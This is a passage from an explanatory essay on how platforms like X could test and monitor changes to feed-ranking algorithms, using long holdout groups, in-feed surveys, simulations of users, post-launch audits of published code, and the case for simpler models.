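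### Longer comparisons and questions in the feed

A company could keep a random group of users on the old ranking for months after launching a new one. Long follow-ups can find effects that short tests miss. For example, the sleep campaign's effect on late-night use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. But the company would have to maintain two rankings, and the comparison group would go without any real improvements.

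Frequent changes to the algorithm make the results harder to interpret. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that X's algorithm would be updated "every 24 to 48 hours". Some changes are large. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the weights published in August cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.

After a year, a comparison group would therefore measure the combined effect of many tweaks. A company might learn that users had become more hostile, but not which tweak was responsible. It could keep a separate group for each major change, but each group would be smaller. If the company also updated the old ranking's model with everyone's data, the two feeds would become more alike, and the measured effect could shrink even as the real effect grew.

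Survey questions in the feed can reveal effects that don't show up in engagement records, as Facebook's surveys did after the 2018 change. Asking the same people before and after a change also makes a test more precise. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64 per cent of the random variation in the second. The test in the example would then need about 14,000 people per group instead of 39,000.

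The company could still have to ask many more people than it needs answers from. If one user in 50 answered both times, it would have to approach about 700,000 people per group, which would be feasible for a large platform but not for a small one. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and the results could mislead if the tweak changes who answers.

The timing of the question matters too. When researchers moved hostile posts down on X, people's feelings towards the other party warmed more according to surveys shown in the feed than according to a survey the day after the study. Some of the extra warmth may have been a passing mood, so companies should ask some people again after they have been away from the app. They should also ask both groups about the belief itself instead of whether the feed influenced it, since people often don't notice such influence.

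Surveys can detect only the changes that somebody thought to ask about. A company that asked users about political hostility would not learn that a tweak to its algorithm had made them overconfident about medicine.

### Forecasts with simulated users

Simulations are cheap, and they can expose a dangerous tweak before any person sees it. In Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare*, the researchers propose building the forecast into the ranker. A company first assigns a cost to an unwanted outcome, such as false posts near the top of the feed. The new ranker then favours orders that the old one would probably have chosen and that are likely to have low costs later:

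new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−future cost)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the old ranker would choose order A 80 per cent of the time and order B 20 per cent, and A has a future penalty of 2 while B has none. The weights are then 0.8 × e⁻² ≈ 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.108 for A and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for B, so the new ranker would choose B about 65 per cent of the time. This version gives equal weight to avoiding the penalty and staying close to the old ranking, but the company can change the balance.

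Calculating the future harms of each feed would be slow, so Tabibian and colleagues train a second ranker in advance to approximate the result. Much of the computation is then done before a user requests a feed, which must appear within about a second. Their tests on synthetic data and data from Reddit suggested that such rankers could reduce misinformation and make discussions more civil while staying close to the original order.

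But their simulation mostly models posts. It predicts how a post's position affects its later votes and comments, and doesn't separately measure what readers believe. Carroll and co-authors did forecast users' preferences, but their learned model badly understated the harm from the recommender that shifted those preferences most. A simulation may be least reliable where a new ranking leads users to behave in ways the old data hardly covers.

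Outsiders can now run some simulations of this kind. X's August release included training code, synthetic data and small versions of its model, according to Antipov. Researchers could change a weight and see which posts rank higher, but they would still have to assume how people respond. A small change in that assumption can determine whether a balanced feed reduces or increases disagreement, as in the earlier example with two opinion groups.

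A company could use simulations to choose what to test and for how long. If a simulation predicts that attitudes will drift for six months, a two-week test is too short. A prediction of no drift is less reliable, because the simulated users may lack the reaction that would cause drift in real users.

### Monitoring after launch

Some faults become visible only after all users have the new feed. In July 2026 X fixed a problem with missing data on mutual follows, which its head of product had blamed for hostile replies. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that the fault may also have filled feeds with accounts that users didn't follow. Narayanan recounts that Instagram withdrew some of its changes after users protested. People can complain about strangers in their replies or an unfamiliar feed, but they are less likely to notice gradual changes in their own beliefs.

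Published code gives outsiders another way to look for problems. In *Auf GitHub*, Pensler quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying the company released its ranking code so people could examine and criticize it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* used AI models to trace how the files fit together, then checked every claim by hand against one fixed version. Such an audit can soon be out of date because updates come every day or two. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar point about the weights Twitter published in 2023, which had already changed once since the release.

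The public code may also be incomplete. In December Mick found labels for posts written to attract replies, and a statement from X that predicted replies to such posts would not count in the ranking. He could not confirm that this penalty was active, because the final switch was missing from the public code. Even the complete code would show only how X ranks posts, so auditors would still need data on users to learn how the ranking affects them.

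A staggered launch in randomly chosen countries, like the one suggested for Facebook's 2018 change, would make monitoring more informative. The company would have to avoid other major changes during the launch, which would slow its engineers down.

Monitoring also finds a problem only after users have been exposed to it. Withdrawing the tweak may not undo the damage if people have followed new accounts or the recommender has been retrained. An earlier model can be restored more easily than users' earlier opinions. The company should save the earlier models and lists of followed accounts so that it can at least tell what has changed.

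### The case for simple models

Some people would prefer that recommenders not forecast how users will change, because software that can predict which posts will change a belief can also search for posts that change it in a chosen direction. The formula of Tabibian and colleagues works with any cost. In their example, the cost is assigned to false posts near the top of a feed, but a platform owner with measurements of users' opinions could instead assign it to support for a rival politician.

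The simulations of long-horizon training showed that recommenders can do harm without anyone intending it. Myopic recommenders did less harm in those simulations, which is a good reason to keep long-term engagement out of the training goal, even if a company uses forecasts for safety.

Using a ranker that optimizes only for immediate engagement doesn't entirely remove the incentive to change users. Suppose a company runs hundreds of tests a year and keeps every tweak that raises engagement. Some of those tweaks may raise it by making users angrier or more dependent on the app. By keeping them, the company would select for changes in its users, even though no part of its software optimizes for future engagement.

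Simple models are often easier to check, but this advantage has limits. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants weren't told how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and guessed which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher.

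People predicted even complex algorithms well if the algorithm used a concept that came readily to mind and formed a single idea, and applied it much as a person would. When any of these conditions failed, people did little better than chance, even with some algorithms that only counted words. A large language model that ranks posts by whether they are about politics can therefore be easier to predict than a short formula.

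Anyone can read the weighted sum that X uses to rank its feed, but the probabilities in it come from a large model that learns from each user's history. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. This simplified the company's software but left auditors with fewer written rules to inspect.

Someone can also predict the order of posts in a feed without being able to predict the feed's side effects. A chronological feed is about as easy to understand as a feed can be, but researchers had to run an experiment on Facebook to learn that it would show users more content from untrustworthy sources.

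A company could limit the risk of steering by keeping its forecasts away from the live ranker, so that the ranker is never trained to optimize them. A separate team would use the forecasts to decide which tweaks need longer tests, and outside researchers could check them against later surveys. Managers could still misuse the forecasts by launching only the tweaks predicted to move opinion in the direction they wanted, so the researchers would also need to see which tweaks the company had rejected.
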